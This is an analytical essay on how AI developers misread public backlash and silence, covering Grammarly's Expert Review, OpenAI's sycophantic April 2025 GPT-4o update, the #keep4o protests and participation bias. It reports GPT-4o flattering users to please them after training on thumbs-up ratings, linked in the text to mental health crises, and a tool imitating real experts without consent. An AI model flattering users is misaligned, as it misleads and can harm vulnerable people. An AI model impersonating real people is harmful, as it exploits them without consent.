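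The backlash came in March 2026, after 198 days without one, and Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice* collects the coverage. Wired described the feature on March 4. Two days later a writer at The Verge reported finding an AI version of their own boss among the experts. On March 11, one week after the Wired article, Superhuman, the company that now owns Grammarly, announced that it was disabling the tool, and later that day the journalist Julia Angwin filed a class action over the use of her name, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities* (2026).

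Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, cited the feature's obscurity as a mitigating factor. Wilkins's *CEO Confronted Over Using AI to Clone Real People Without Their Consent* quotes him telling The Verge's editor that it was "fairly buried" and that it "took months for anybody to even sort of find it." But if nobody had found it, the company learned nothing in those months about whether the experts would accept it. Users could see the names, but the people named had no reason to open Grammarly. Angwin learned about it from another journalist's reporting, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grammarly Sued Over Feature Touting Unwitting ‘Expert’ Feedback* (2026). Even looking did not always help. When a writer at The Atlantic pasted in many of her own articles, the tool kept suggesting other people.

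Suppose, in the invented example, that there is only a 10% chance that the likely objectors have noticed the feature so far, and that no storm can start until they do. The chance of a storm falls from 60% to 6% if most people object, and from 20% to 2% if they do not. A quiet period then lowers the developer's estimate of the chance that most people object from 30% to only 29%, instead of to 18%. So before a developer can take any comfort from a lack of complaints, it has to check whether the people affected know the feature exists. Superhuman could easily have checked this for Expert Review, because it had a list of their names.

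### What exactly are people objecting to?

After a backlash, the developer still has to work out what people object to. As with Muse Image tagging, they may be objecting to the feature, its default setting, the company, or AI in general, and a single backlash is not enough to tell which.

Mehrotra's first explanation was that experts were worried that the tool "misrepresented their voices". If so, Superhuman could fix the problem with better imitations. But Angwin sued over the commercial use of her name without her consent, which a more convincing imitation would not fix. John Kaag, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, told Times Higher Education that the tool implied a participation that scholars had never agreed to. Kaag had already recorded 30 hours of commentary on Thoreau's *Walden* for a chatbot made by another company, Rebind, so he evidently does not object to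 AI versions of scholars as such. That makes his criticism unusually informative, because most people who post in anger leave no record of what they would have accepted instead.

Sora's launch came closer than most to a useful comparison, because OpenAI used an opt-in for people's faces and an opt-out for copyrighted characters in the same app. The studios and agencies were angriest about the characters. This suggests that the default mattered more to them than any general dislike of OpenAI or AI video, although characters and faces differ in many other ways.

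The #keep4o protesters wanted GPT-4o back, but for different reasons. Lai and a second researcher read all 1,482 posts and found that about 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work, and about 6% did both. Most posts (59%) fitted none of the researchers' ten categories. Many users also resented having no say, and one wrote, "We paid for model choices, not a single forced funnel." Lai argues that this loss of choice turned private grievances into a collective protest about rights, but the study covers posts from a single moment and cannot establish causation.

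Over a longer period, people used the slogan to raise even more issues. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) used a language model to classify 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Besides expressing attachment to GPT-4o, users questioned whether its replacements were adequate and whether OpenAI had made its decisions reasonably. During those months, OpenAI also confirmed that it sometimes switched users to a different model in the middle of a sensitive conversation, regardless of which one they had picked.

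Someone who relies on GPT-4o for work might be content with a few months' notice and a stable version, but someone who regards it as a friend probably would not be. Someone who objects to having no choice might be satisfied with a menu of models, even if they never select GPT-4o. OpenAI gave all of them something by restoring the model for paying users. That was a sensible way to calm the backlash but a poor way to learn which complaint mattered most. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it gave about two weeks' notice, which would have addressed a complaint about suddenness but not one about losing a companion.

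### The GPT-4o update that users liked in tests

The best argument for taking a backlash seriously comes from an earlier episode with the same model. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them to please them. The update had done well on the company's usual measurements.

OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding responses that score well on several signals. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update that added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

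Before release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests it used to decide whether to launch tracked sycophancy. It then A/B tested the update with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that, according to four employees, this version, known internally as HH, also made people more likely to come back each day.

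Some of the people whose job was to talk to the model and judge how it felt told OpenAI that it seemed slightly off. The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a Slack channel to discuss it. OpenAI chose to go with the numbers over these impressions.

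| When (2025) | Evidence | What it indicated |
|---|---|---|
| March | Emails to Sam Altman and other leaders | Some users were having "incredible conversations" with ChatGPT |
| Before release | Fixed test questions | Good results, but no launch test for sycophancy |
| Before release | A/B test | Users preferred the update and returned more often |
| Before release | Expert testers | The model felt slightly off |
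| April 25–27 | Public complaints, usage data, internal signals | The model was flattering people absurdly |
| From April 28 | Review of the training | OpenAI had given too much weight to answers that users liked |

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it on Friday. Complaints started right away. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

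People tend to like flattery when they receive it, which is one reason the ratings missed what the complainers saw so quickly. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than answers that did not flatter them. A thumbs-up records whether someone enjoyed one answer, but the problem with flattery becomes clearer over many answers. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the rollback, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and thanked everyone who had spoken up.

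This backlash was good evidence largely because OpenAI could check it. The complaints described a specific behavior, anyone could reproduce it by typing in a silly business plan, and OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it. OpenAI did not need to know whether 10% or 60% of its users objected. The identification problem is serious when a developer wants to know how many people object, but it matters much less when the developer can confirm the fault for itself.

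For the same reason, the episode is weak support for using a backlash to measure what people will accept. The A/B test may well have measured that correctly. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the anger to the "most vocal" of them. Perhaps most of the others enjoyed the compliments. OpenAI withdrew the update because this kind of flattery can harm people even if they like it, which is a judgment about whether the update deserved to be accepted, not whether people would accept it.

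Users' complaints also left out much of the problem. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, but Altman acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates, including GG, had been too sycophantic. Users had reacted to a sudden jump in flattery and said less about the level it had already reached. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Some people in conversations like these were spending hours a day with the chatbot and had no wish to complain. People who believe a chatbot's flattery are much less likely to post a screenshot of it than people who laugh at it. The emails Altman received in March came from users who thought ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

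In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating, and some of the #keep4o protesters complained that the new model was cold. Within four months, OpenAI had faced backlashes from users who found ChatGPT too eager to please and from users who missed its warmth. OpenAI could not tell from either backlash whether the two groups contained quite different people or agreed more than it seems, with both wanting a friendly model that was honest with them.

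OpenAI may not have needed a public release to discover the problem, either. Its own testers had sensed something wrong, and its competitor Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI maintained that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems that its tests miss, and this episode partly supports that claim. But the company also promised to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when the A/B results look good, and said it might add an early trial for users who opt in. Volunteers in such a trial could have found the problem before the update reached everyone else.

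## Whose reaction gets heard

In an early trial, OpenAI could have asked its volunteers what they thought, but people in a backlash have to speak up without being asked. Their objections reach a developer only if they know about the release and object publicly, where many others will see it.

How visible a group's complaints are depends on how many members know about a product, what share of those post about it, and how many views each post gets. These factors multiply. As an invented example, suppose 100,000 actors and 100,000 bystanders all dislike a tool that puts people's faces into strangers' pictures. If 90% of the actors know about the tool, 5% of those post about it and each post gets 1,000 views, the actors' complaints get 4.5 million views. If 5% of the bystanders know, 0.5% of those post and each post gets 100 views, the bystanders' complaints get 2,500 views. The actors' complaints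 get 1,800 times as many views, even though the groups are the same size and have the same objection.

### Who knows about the release

When OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the people who relied on it found out the next time they opened ChatGPT. The experts whose names Grammarly used learned about it from the press, more than six months after it started. A developer should therefore expect users who lose something to complain quickly, and bystanders affected by something new to complain late or not at all.

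People can also hear about a feature without realizing that it applies to them. Muse Image tagging covered public Instagram accounts, and many people don't know whether their accounts are public. Pew Research Center's *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter* compared users' beliefs about their privacy settings in 2021 with the actual settings. Of roughly a thousand adults who shared their account names, 36% thought their account was private or were not sure, and 83% of those people had public accounts. So about three in ten of the whole group had public accounts without knowing it. Instagram users may be better informed, but anyone who made the same mistake there could have read about tagging and assumed it did not apply to them.

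Some people also hear about a release through their profession. SAG-AFTRA alerted its members to the tagging feature, while a teacher with a public account had to come across the story by chance.

### Who speaks up

Most people who know about a release will never post about it, because most people hardly post at all. Pew Research Center examined 917 public Twitter accounts over three months in 2021 and found that the most active quarter of users produced 97% of the tweets. The typical user in that group posted 65 times a month, while the typical user outside it posted nothing. An earlier Pew analysis, covered by Courthouse News, found that 6% of users wrote 73% of the tweets about national politics.

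The psychologists Claire Robertson, Kareena del Rosario and Jay Van Bavel argued in 2024 that this concentration turns social media into a funhouse mirror of social norms. According to TechSpot, Van Bavel says the most active 10% of users post around 97% of political tweets. In *How a small but vocal minority of social media users distort reality*, he says that people with extreme beliefs post by far the most, which misleads readers about what the average person thinks. The University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (2026) argues that the distortion influences which policies political parties pursue. A product team that reads X to find out what the public wants faces much the same distortion.

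A small group can write nearly everything and still be representative if its members think like everyone else, and there is some evidence that they often do. Pew Research Center (2019) found that the most active tenth of American Twitter users were more likely than other users to be women and to tweet about politics, but that many of their attitudes differed only modestly.

This is a fair reason to doubt that heavy posters are usually extremists. It is less reassuring about a backlash, because Pew compared people by how much they post overall, while people join a backlash because of their opinion of one feature. An Instagram user who had no objection to tagging had little reason to post about it. This leads to participation bias, in which even a modest difference between those who speak up and those who do not can badly distort the picture of what users think.

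### A small bias in a very large crowd

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error in a self-selected sample:

error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

In a backlash, N is the number of people who could have posted, and n is the number who did. The error is the gap between the share of posters who object and the share of all N people who object. The standard deviation σ measures how divided people are. For a yes-or-no opinion, it is 0.5 if they split evenly and 0 if they all agree. The correlation ρ measures how closely posting goes with objecting, and is 0 if objectors are no more likely to post than anyone else.

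Suppose half of a product's 10 million users object to a feature, 100,000 of the 10 million post about it, and the correlation between objecting and posting is 0.01. The square root of the ratio of non-posters to posters is about 9.95, so the error is 0.01 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 5 percentage points, and 55% of the posters object. A random sample of about 100 people would typically miss by the same amount, so the 100,000 posters give the developer about as much information about overall opinion as that sample would.

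Meng shows that when 1% of people respond and opinion splits evenly, the correlation between objecting and posting cannot exceed about 0.1, so a correlation of 0.01 is larger than it seems. In the example, 1.1% of objectors post and 0.9% of everybody else, which is a small difference. The table shows what happens as objectors become more likely to post while half of all users still object.

| How likely objectors are to post, compared with others | Share of posters who object | Correlation | Equivalent random sample |
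|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 55% | 0.01 | 100 people |
| 1.5 times | 60% | 0.02 | 25 people |
| 3 times | 75% | 0.05 | 4 people |
| 19 times | 95% | 0.09 | 1 person |

Real backlashes probably look more like the bottom rows. A bigger crowd does not help if the posting rate stays the same. With a correlation of 0.01, 10 million posters among a billion users would still be only about as accurate as a random sample of 100 people. A developer that treated the original 100,000 posters as a random sample would calculate a margin of error of about 0.3 points, when the true error is 5 points.

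Meng's example is the 2016 American presidential election. Trump supporters were slightly less willing than others to say in a large survey how they would vote. The correlation between supporting Trump and answering was about −0.005. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of all eligible voters, would have been about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) used official counts of COVID-19 vaccine doses to check three surveys of how many American adults had received a first dose.

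| Survey | Typical responses | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey was the most accurate, largely because Ipsos recruited its panel by mail from a list of home addresses and gave tablets and internet access to people who lacked them. By April the Facebook survey was only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than 10 people. Its errors also grew from January to May, so it did not measure change reliably either. A rise in complaints can mislead a developer just as their level can, because participation can also change over time. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that the larger survey was also less accurate in India, where one with about 25,000 responses was off by 37 points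 on average and one with 2,700 was off by 14.

These surveys at least invited a broad range of people and adjusted the results for age and sex, neither of which happens in a backlash. The developer also cannot calculate the correlation from the posts, because everyone in that sample posted. This is the identification problem again, and solving it requires information from outside the posts.

None of this matters much when a developer can check a complaint itself, as OpenAI could with the flattering version of GPT-4o. Meng's formula also assumes that people report their opinions accurately, and they have some incentive not to on social media.

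### Which posts travel

Social media platforms choose which posts to show each user, mostly by predicting what that person will click on, share or reply to. Milli, Carroll and colleagues measured the effect on Twitter in February 2023 (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets without knowing which list each came from.

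The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than those in the chronological list, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but they valued its political tweets less than the chronological ones. So an angry post can spread widely among people who would rather not have seen it, and a developer who counts views and shares will mistake some of that reach for agreement.

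People also learn what to post from the likes and shares they get. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, trained software to recognize moral outrage and ran it on 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 users. If a user's outraged posts got twice as many likes and shares as usual, that user expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day. The effect is small, and the tweets alone can't prove that the feedback caused it, but two experiments on a simulated Twitter, with 240 participants in total, supported a causal link. An earlier study by Brady, cited in *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, found that each word that was both moral and emotional raised a tweet's expected shares by about 20%. Someone who mildly dislikes an opt-out default therefore has a reason to call it a violation.

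Readers then overestimate how outraged writers are. Brady asked people how outraged they had felt while writing particular tweets, and others who read those tweets inferred more outrage than the writers reported. Readers also overestimate how many people are expressing it. In three nationally representative American studies, *People Overestimate How Many Social Media Users Post Harmful Content* found that people thought 43% of Reddit users had posted severely toxic comments, when small and very active groups write most of them. Product managers presumably make the same mistakes when they read complaints about their own work.

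Data from the outrage study suggest how much a raw count of posts can mislead. To train their software, Brady and colleagues labeled 2,500 tweets from the days after United Airlines had a passenger dragged off an overbooked plane in April 2017. Only 20% expressed moral outrage, even though the incident caused a famous backlash.

Complaints that build up slowly are easy to miss. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 137,154 posts from the largest Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about using it for therapy or companionship began to increase soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the paper's monitoring method could have detected the change by that October. The change did not become a public issue until April 2025, when ChatGPT's absurd flattery gave people something funny to share. Thousands of users had already described their attachment to ChatGPT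 on the forum, but no single post was striking enough to make the news.

### GPT-4o, removed twice

All three filters affected what OpenAI heard when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. GPT-4o's users noticed at once. Over the next week, people posted on r/ChatGPT about 700 times a day, up from the usual 125. Dai and colleagues identified 1,332 posts that complained about GPT-5, the loss of GPT-4o or missing conversations. At least 406 of these (30.5%) involved emotional engagement with the chatbot. OpenAI's research had found that only about 2% of messages to ChatGPT concerned companionship or social or emotional matters.

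The comparison is rough. One figure is a share of complaints and the other is a share of messages, and a person who mostly uses ChatGPT for spreadsheets may still care a great deal about a few personal conversations. The researchers also defined emotional engagement broadly. Of the 406 posts, 164 were about therapy or companionship, and the rest included grief over lost chats and criticism of emotional limits on the models. Reddit's members also tend to be young, male, white and educated, so they don't represent ChatGPT's users as a whole. Still, these problems can't easily explain a gap as large as 30% to 2%. People with emotional ties to ChatGPT were almost certainly far overrepresented among those who complained.

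According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, OpenAI decided within 24 hours to bring GPT-4o back because of overwhelming requests from paying customers. Only paying customers regained access, although free users, who had no subscription to cancel, had lost the model too.

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o after all. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that the earlier feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had better personalities and let users adjust qualities such as warmth. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold. This time OpenAI went ahead and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, though it kept the model available to software developers. GPT-5.1, one of the two models shaped by the earlier feedback, followed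 on March 11, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

The 0.1% figure is useful, and counting angry posts could not have produced it, but it probably makes the group look smaller than it was. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% could easily be several hundred thousand people. Most users could not have chosen GPT-4o, because OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. The figure also leaves out everyone who had already stopped using ChatGPT.

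OpenAI reached opposite decisions about the same model within six months, although the loudest objectors seem to have been a small minority both times. It based its August decision on how strongly they felt and its February decision mainly on how few they were, and neither approach is obviously wrong.

### When a small group should count for more

A defender of learning from backlash can argue that participation bias is often an advantage rather than a defect. Opinion polls give the same weight to someone who barely cares as to someone whose life a feature has upset. Complaining takes effort, so people who complain tend to be those with the most at stake, and a developer ought to hear from them first.

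If replacing a model made 980 users better off by 1 point each and 20 users worse off by 100 points each, a vote would favor the replacement by 49 to 1, even though it would do 2,000 points of harm for 980 points of benefit. A backlash from the 20 would push the developer toward the better choice. The experts Grammarly named were also a tiny minority, and no number of satisfied users would have answered their complaint about consent.

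But a backlash is a poor measure of how strongly people feel. Posting is easier for someone with a large following and a habit of arguing online than for someone who must first admit to strangers that they confide in a chatbot. Among posts by people who relied on ChatGPT emotionally, Dai and colleagues found that 6.6% of those about companionship mentioned a recent decline in quality, compared with 1.0% of those about therapy. The therapy users may have been more content, or people in distress may have other things to write about, and the complaints alone don't show which.

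A developer that gives extra weight to intense effects also has to consider the users who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, even though they had no hashtag campaign.

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why some groups make themselves heard and others don't. Suppose a feature costs a million people $1 each and five companies $200,000 each, so each group loses $1 million in total. If a $50,000 campaign would get the feature withdrawn, any one of the companies would gain by paying for all of it, but no individual would, and each can hope that others will pay because everyone benefits whether or not they help. Olson concluded that large groups with small individual stakes usually stay unorganized unless they can offer members something extra for taking part, as unions do with insurance or legal help.

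Social media has weakened this obstacle. *Digital Social Norm Enforcement*, a study of online firestorms, argues that platforms keep motivated people informed about behavior they consider wrong and let them respond with a comment. Joining in takes almost no effort, which helps explain how ChatGPT users with no union or law firm could sustain the #keep4o protest. But those users already had a product, a forum and a grievance in common. People in the background of other people's holiday photos would struggle to find one another, even if they all objected, because they have no such connection.

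So a loud minority may have a strong claim, a strong organization, or both, and a developer needs to tell these apart. It can do this by imagining the same complaint coming from one person with no followers and no lawyer. SAG-AFTRA's objection to tagging would still be strong, because a nurse with a public account has the same reason as an actor to want to be asked first. So would the Hollywood studios' objection to Sora's opt-out default, which applied equally to any illustrator who had invented a character. The Sora users who wanted Pikachu back were also loud, but apart from their numbers they had little to support their complaint except that they had enjoyed using the character for a few days.

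The GPT-4o protesters are a harder case. A single user's grief at losing a companion is a good reason for OpenAI to give notice and offer help with the change, but a weaker reason to keep running a model that had harmed other people. The developer has to weigh these reasons to judge whether its decision is acceptable, because the size and volume of the protest only show whether people accept it.

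### Who is left to give feedback next time

People who dislike a release can also leave. When a product gets worse, customers can stop buying it or complain, responses that the economist Albert Hirschman called exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). A complaint carries more weight if the customer could leave, as OpenAI's subscribers could. But when leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality often go first, and the company loses its best critics. Hirschman gave the example of parents who move their children to private schools instead of pressing the public school to improve.

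When users who object to a product leave, the developer's later user surveys understate the objection. If 300 of a product's 1,000 users object to a new feature and 200 of them leave, 100 of the remaining 800 object. The share has fallen from 30% to 12.5%, though nobody has changed their mind. A developer that surveys its users six months later, even with perfect random sampling, will conclude that people have come to accept the feature. User surveys also leave out bystanders, who were never customers and so can't show their objection by leaving.

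*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) examines what could happen if a developer then trains its AI on feedback from the people who stayed. It starts with an earlier experiment in which 1,884 Americans chose between AI systems. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to pick Grok, and Democrats were more likely to pick Anthropic's Claude, even when accurate answers earned them money. Participants returned to a model they had chosen before 71% of the time.

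The researchers next trained two copies of each of three small or medium-sized open models on simulated feedback. One copy learned from an audience that was 90% Democratic and the other from one that was 90% Republican. They then gave both copies 160 survey questions that were not used in training and on which the parties disagreed sharply. The two copies answered 12% of the questions differently for one model, 21% for another and 41% for the third. In all 15 training runs, the average difference went in the expected political direction.

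Finally, they simulated 5,000 users choosing repeatedly among four similar models, each of which adjusted to its own users. When users cared enough about political fit and the models adapted strongly enough, small initial differences between the models grew. A model that leaned slightly to one side attracted more users from that side, adjusted to them, and leaned further.

This shows that the process is possible, but not that it is happening. The researchers chose the 90/10 split to make any effect easy to see, and real audiences are more mixed. With gentler training, two of the models differed on fewer than 4% of questions. Nobody has yet shown that users would notice the differences and switch because of them. But the process does not depend on politics. If users who dislike a chatbot's warmth leave and those who love it stay, the remaining users' ratings will favor more warmth, which will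 give others who find it too warm even more reason to leave.

Pooling feedback from different audiences largely stopped the two copies from drifting apart. In a smaller test, they disagreed on 32% of questions when each learned from its own audience and on 4% when both learned from the whole population. But competing companies have little reason to share their users' ratings. Pooling also recovers feedback only from people who switched to another AI system, because those who stopped using AI altogether don't give any ratings.

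## Whether silence and continued use mean acceptance

Most people who encounter a new AI feature keep using the product without protest, and a developer can easily conclude that they accept the feature. A respectable argument supports that conclusion. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed that economists infer people's preferences from their choices. Choices have an advantage over talk as evidence, because choosing means giving something up. People sometimes tell an interviewer that they would hate a product and then use it every day.

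A developer that takes silence and continued use of a feature as acceptance assumes that people who objected would have complained, that people who kept using the feature preferred having it to going without, and that this preference amounts to approval. If the developer wants to justify keeping the feature, it also has to assume that whatever people accept is all right to do to them. Any of these assumptions can be false while the others are true.

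### Why people say nothing

Some silent users approve. The subscribers who still used GPT-4o in January 2026, when newer models were available, had to pick it from a menu, so their use is good evidence that they liked it.

Some silent users are indifferent. Google may record someone who scrolls past the AI summary above its search results as a user, even if that person has no opinion of it. Others don't know there is anything to object to, like the owners of Meta's smart glasses who had unannounced face-recognition code on their phones in early 2026.

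People who stay silent and keep using a product may be resigned to it rather than accepting of it. A person may expect strangers to read their ChatGPT conversations one day and dislike the idea, but assume they can't prevent it. Some people also have no real alternative. In April 2025 WhatsApp described its new Meta AI button as "entirely optional", although users could not remove it. They could ignore the button or leave the app that their friends and family used.

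Usage records rarely separate these people, but a clear notice and a working off switch would separate some of them.

| Reason for silence | Likely response to a clear notice and an off switch |
|---|---|
| Approval | Keep the feature on |
| Indifference | Keep whatever setting they find |
| Ignorance | Find out about the feature, then decide |
| Resignation | Turn it off, if they believe the switch works |
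| No alternative | Turn it off |

Apparent acceptance depends heavily on whether a feature is on or off by default. Suppose a developer shows all its users a notice about a feature that is already on for a random half of them and off for the rest. Of those who start with it on, 90% leave it on. Of those who start with it off, 30% turn it on. Roughly 30% of users then want the feature enough to act, 10% dislike it enough to act, and 60% keep whichever setting they are given. If the developer had only tried turning the feature on by default, it would have seen 90% apparent acceptance, two-thirds of it from people who would also have left the feature off.

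### Confiding in a chatbot without trusting it

The fullest account of resignation is *The Corporate Cultivation of Digital Resignation* (2019), by the communication scholars Nora Draper and Joseph Turow. They say people experience "digital resignation" when they want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. They built on a 2015 survey of 1,506 American adults, in which 58% agreed both that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online and that they had come to accept having little. People who knew more about what marketers could do with their data were more willing to trade it for a supermarket discount, which is a problem for the view that informed use shows consent.

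Draper and Turow also argue that companies encourage this resignation with unreadable privacy policies and hard-to-find settings, and that they benefit because resigned customers seldom organize. A skeptic could answer that it is easy to say in a survey that you want control over your data, and that people who really wanted it would put up with some inconvenience to get it. This objection has some force where a convenient alternative exists, but much less where people can refuse only by giving up a service that everyone else uses.

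Tran, Lu and colleagues, in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, looked for a similar gap among 300 American ChatGPT users. They recruited from an online panel, and the sample had a higher proportion of men, Democrats and graduates than the country as a whole, so its percentages don't describe ChatGPT users in general. In the sample, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, and 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, so at least 29% must have done both.

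The researchers call this a stark disconnect, but people also tell their doctors sensitive things without disapproving of doctors. Patients, though, generally expect their doctors to keep what they say private. When the respondents were asked whether their chats would stay private, they averaged 40 on a scale from 0 (strong disagreement) to 100 (strong agreement), which makes their willingness to share sensitive things harder to explain.

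Resignation might explain this, or the users might have thought the advice was worth the risk. Other answers suggest that they had not entirely given up on control. Their average willingness to let chatbots use their chat history for more personal responses was 63 out of 100, but for email it was 17. Offering a premium subscription worth $200 a month raised the email figure only to 25.

Tran and colleagues also had each person judge 30 invented scenarios in which some organization received their ChatGPT conversations. Respondents rated the appropriateness of these at an average of 38 out of 100, and whether the recipient was a hospital or a big technology company made no detectable difference. Ratings were about 4 points lower when nobody had told the user about the collection than when someone had asked first, a small but real effect. People may behave differently when they face a real offer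 rather than an invented scenario. Still, the same people kept using ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not have learned from their usage how they felt about sharing the conversations.

Posts on a Reddit forum also suggest that some of the people who tell ChatGPT the most worry about doing so. Dai and colleagues found that people who wrote about using ChatGPT for therapy, without describing it as a companion, mentioned privacy concerns in 3.5% of their posts, compared with 1.6% of all posts on the forum.

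### What people accept and what deserves acceptance

Even if a developer overcame these problems and established that most people approve of a feature, it would still have to decide whether the feature deserves to be accepted. In "Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability" (2017), the philosopher Behnam Taebi distinguishes social acceptance, the fact that a community accepts or merely tolerates a technology, from ethical acceptability, which depends on reflection about the moral issues that the technology raises.

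Taebi's main example is a nuclear waste repository shared by several countries. A community might agree to host one, perhaps in return for money. Its agreement would not show that one country should take the waste from reactors that supplied electricity to others. It also would not represent the people who will live near the site centuries from now. Even a well-run opinion survey can reach only people who are alive and live in the area it covers.

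He does not conclude that ethicists should decide alone, because he thinks ethical analysis lacks evidence it needs when it ignores what affected people think. He proposes a method that the philosopher John Rawls called wide reflective equilibrium, in which people compare their judgments about particular cases with general principles and background theories, and revise each until they fit together. Public opinion can change the conclusion under this method, but a majority view does not determine it.

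With AI features, bystanders are often in the position of Taebi's future generations. Even if every owner of Meta's smart glasses loved face recognition, Meta would still owe a justification to the people those owners looked at. People also sometimes reject a technology for poor reasons, as many in the industry would say they did with Facebook in 2006.

### How Facebook's News Feed became normal

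On September 5, 2006, Facebook began showing each user a running list of what their friends were doing on the site. Its around 9 million users, most of them students, could already find nearly all of this information by visiting their friends' pages one at a time. Ben Parr, a student at Northwestern University, started a group called Students Against Facebook News Feed, and about 700,000 people joined the protest. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, first told users to calm down. Three days after the launch he apologized and added controls over what the feed would report, but he kept the feed.

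David Kirkpatrick reports in *The Facebook Effect* (2010) that users viewed 12 billion pages that August and 22 billion in October. Facebook had good reason to be encouraged, but the comparison overstates the feed's effect. Students returned from summer vacation between those months, and on September 26 Facebook opened to anyone aged 13 or over with an email address.

Perhaps the protesters had misjudged the feed. Perhaps they were right about its drawbacks but then found that they enjoyed it more than the drawbacks bothered them. Or they may have still disliked it but grown tired of saying so.

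They could reasonably object to the change even though the information had already been visible. In "Facebook's Privacy Trainwreck" (2008), the researcher danah boyd compared the experience to shouting over loud music just as the music stops. Everyone nearby could in principle have heard you before, but now they do.

It is also unclear how many protesters changed their minds, because Facebook grew so quickly that News Feed could have become normal even if none of them did. Facebook had 100 million users by August 2008. If all 700,000 protesters had still objected, their share of users would have fallen from about 8% to 0.7%.

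*Silent Listeners* (2013), by Fred Stutzman, Ralph Gross and Alessandro Acquisti, offers some evidence about people who stayed. It followed 5,076 Facebook users at Carnegie Mellon University from 2005 to 2011. For several years these users showed less and less personal information to strangers on the university's network, until changes to Facebook's settings partly reversed the trend. They seem to have still cared about privacy. But the study did not isolate the effect of News Feed, and someone who hides a phone number from strangers may still enjoy reading about friends.

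A better test would follow the same people over time and let them go back to using Facebook without the feed. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster observed that preferences formed by learning tend to last when circumstances change back, while those formed by habit tend to reverse. Facebook had grown college by college, so it could have left the feed off at some colleges for a year and then let students everywhere choose. If students who had lived with the feed lost it for a few months and still wanted it back, they had probably learned something about its value. If they soon stopped missing it, habit was the more likely explanation. If many students switched the feed off at the first opportunity, Facebook would have known that they had only given up objecting. Without such a test, the most plausible reading is that many people came to like the feed and a fair number kept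 their original worry.

ChatGPT has become ordinary with less resistance. Dai and colleagues describe its "domestication" on r/ChatGPT, meaning the way people absorb a strange technology into everyday life. Among posts asking for help, the share asking how to use ChatGPT or seeking guidance fell from 61% in January 2023 to 26% in November 2025, while the share complaining that it was not working as expected rose from 17% to 32%. People also speculated less about the technology's future and compared it less often with Google search.

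This is good evidence that ChatGPT has become familiar, at least to people who post on Reddit, but weak evidence that they approve of it. People tend to post about things that are new or that stir their feelings, so they may stop posting about a topic because they are happy with it or because they no longer find it remarkable. People can also regard something as normal without liking it, as with parking fines. On the same forum, concern about privacy grew as ChatGPT became more familiar, which suggests that familiarity and approval are different.

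### When the release changes the preference

By 2008, News Feed had helped to form what its users wanted, so even a perfect record of what they wanted that year would not solve the problem Rahwan raised in his remark about values and technology.

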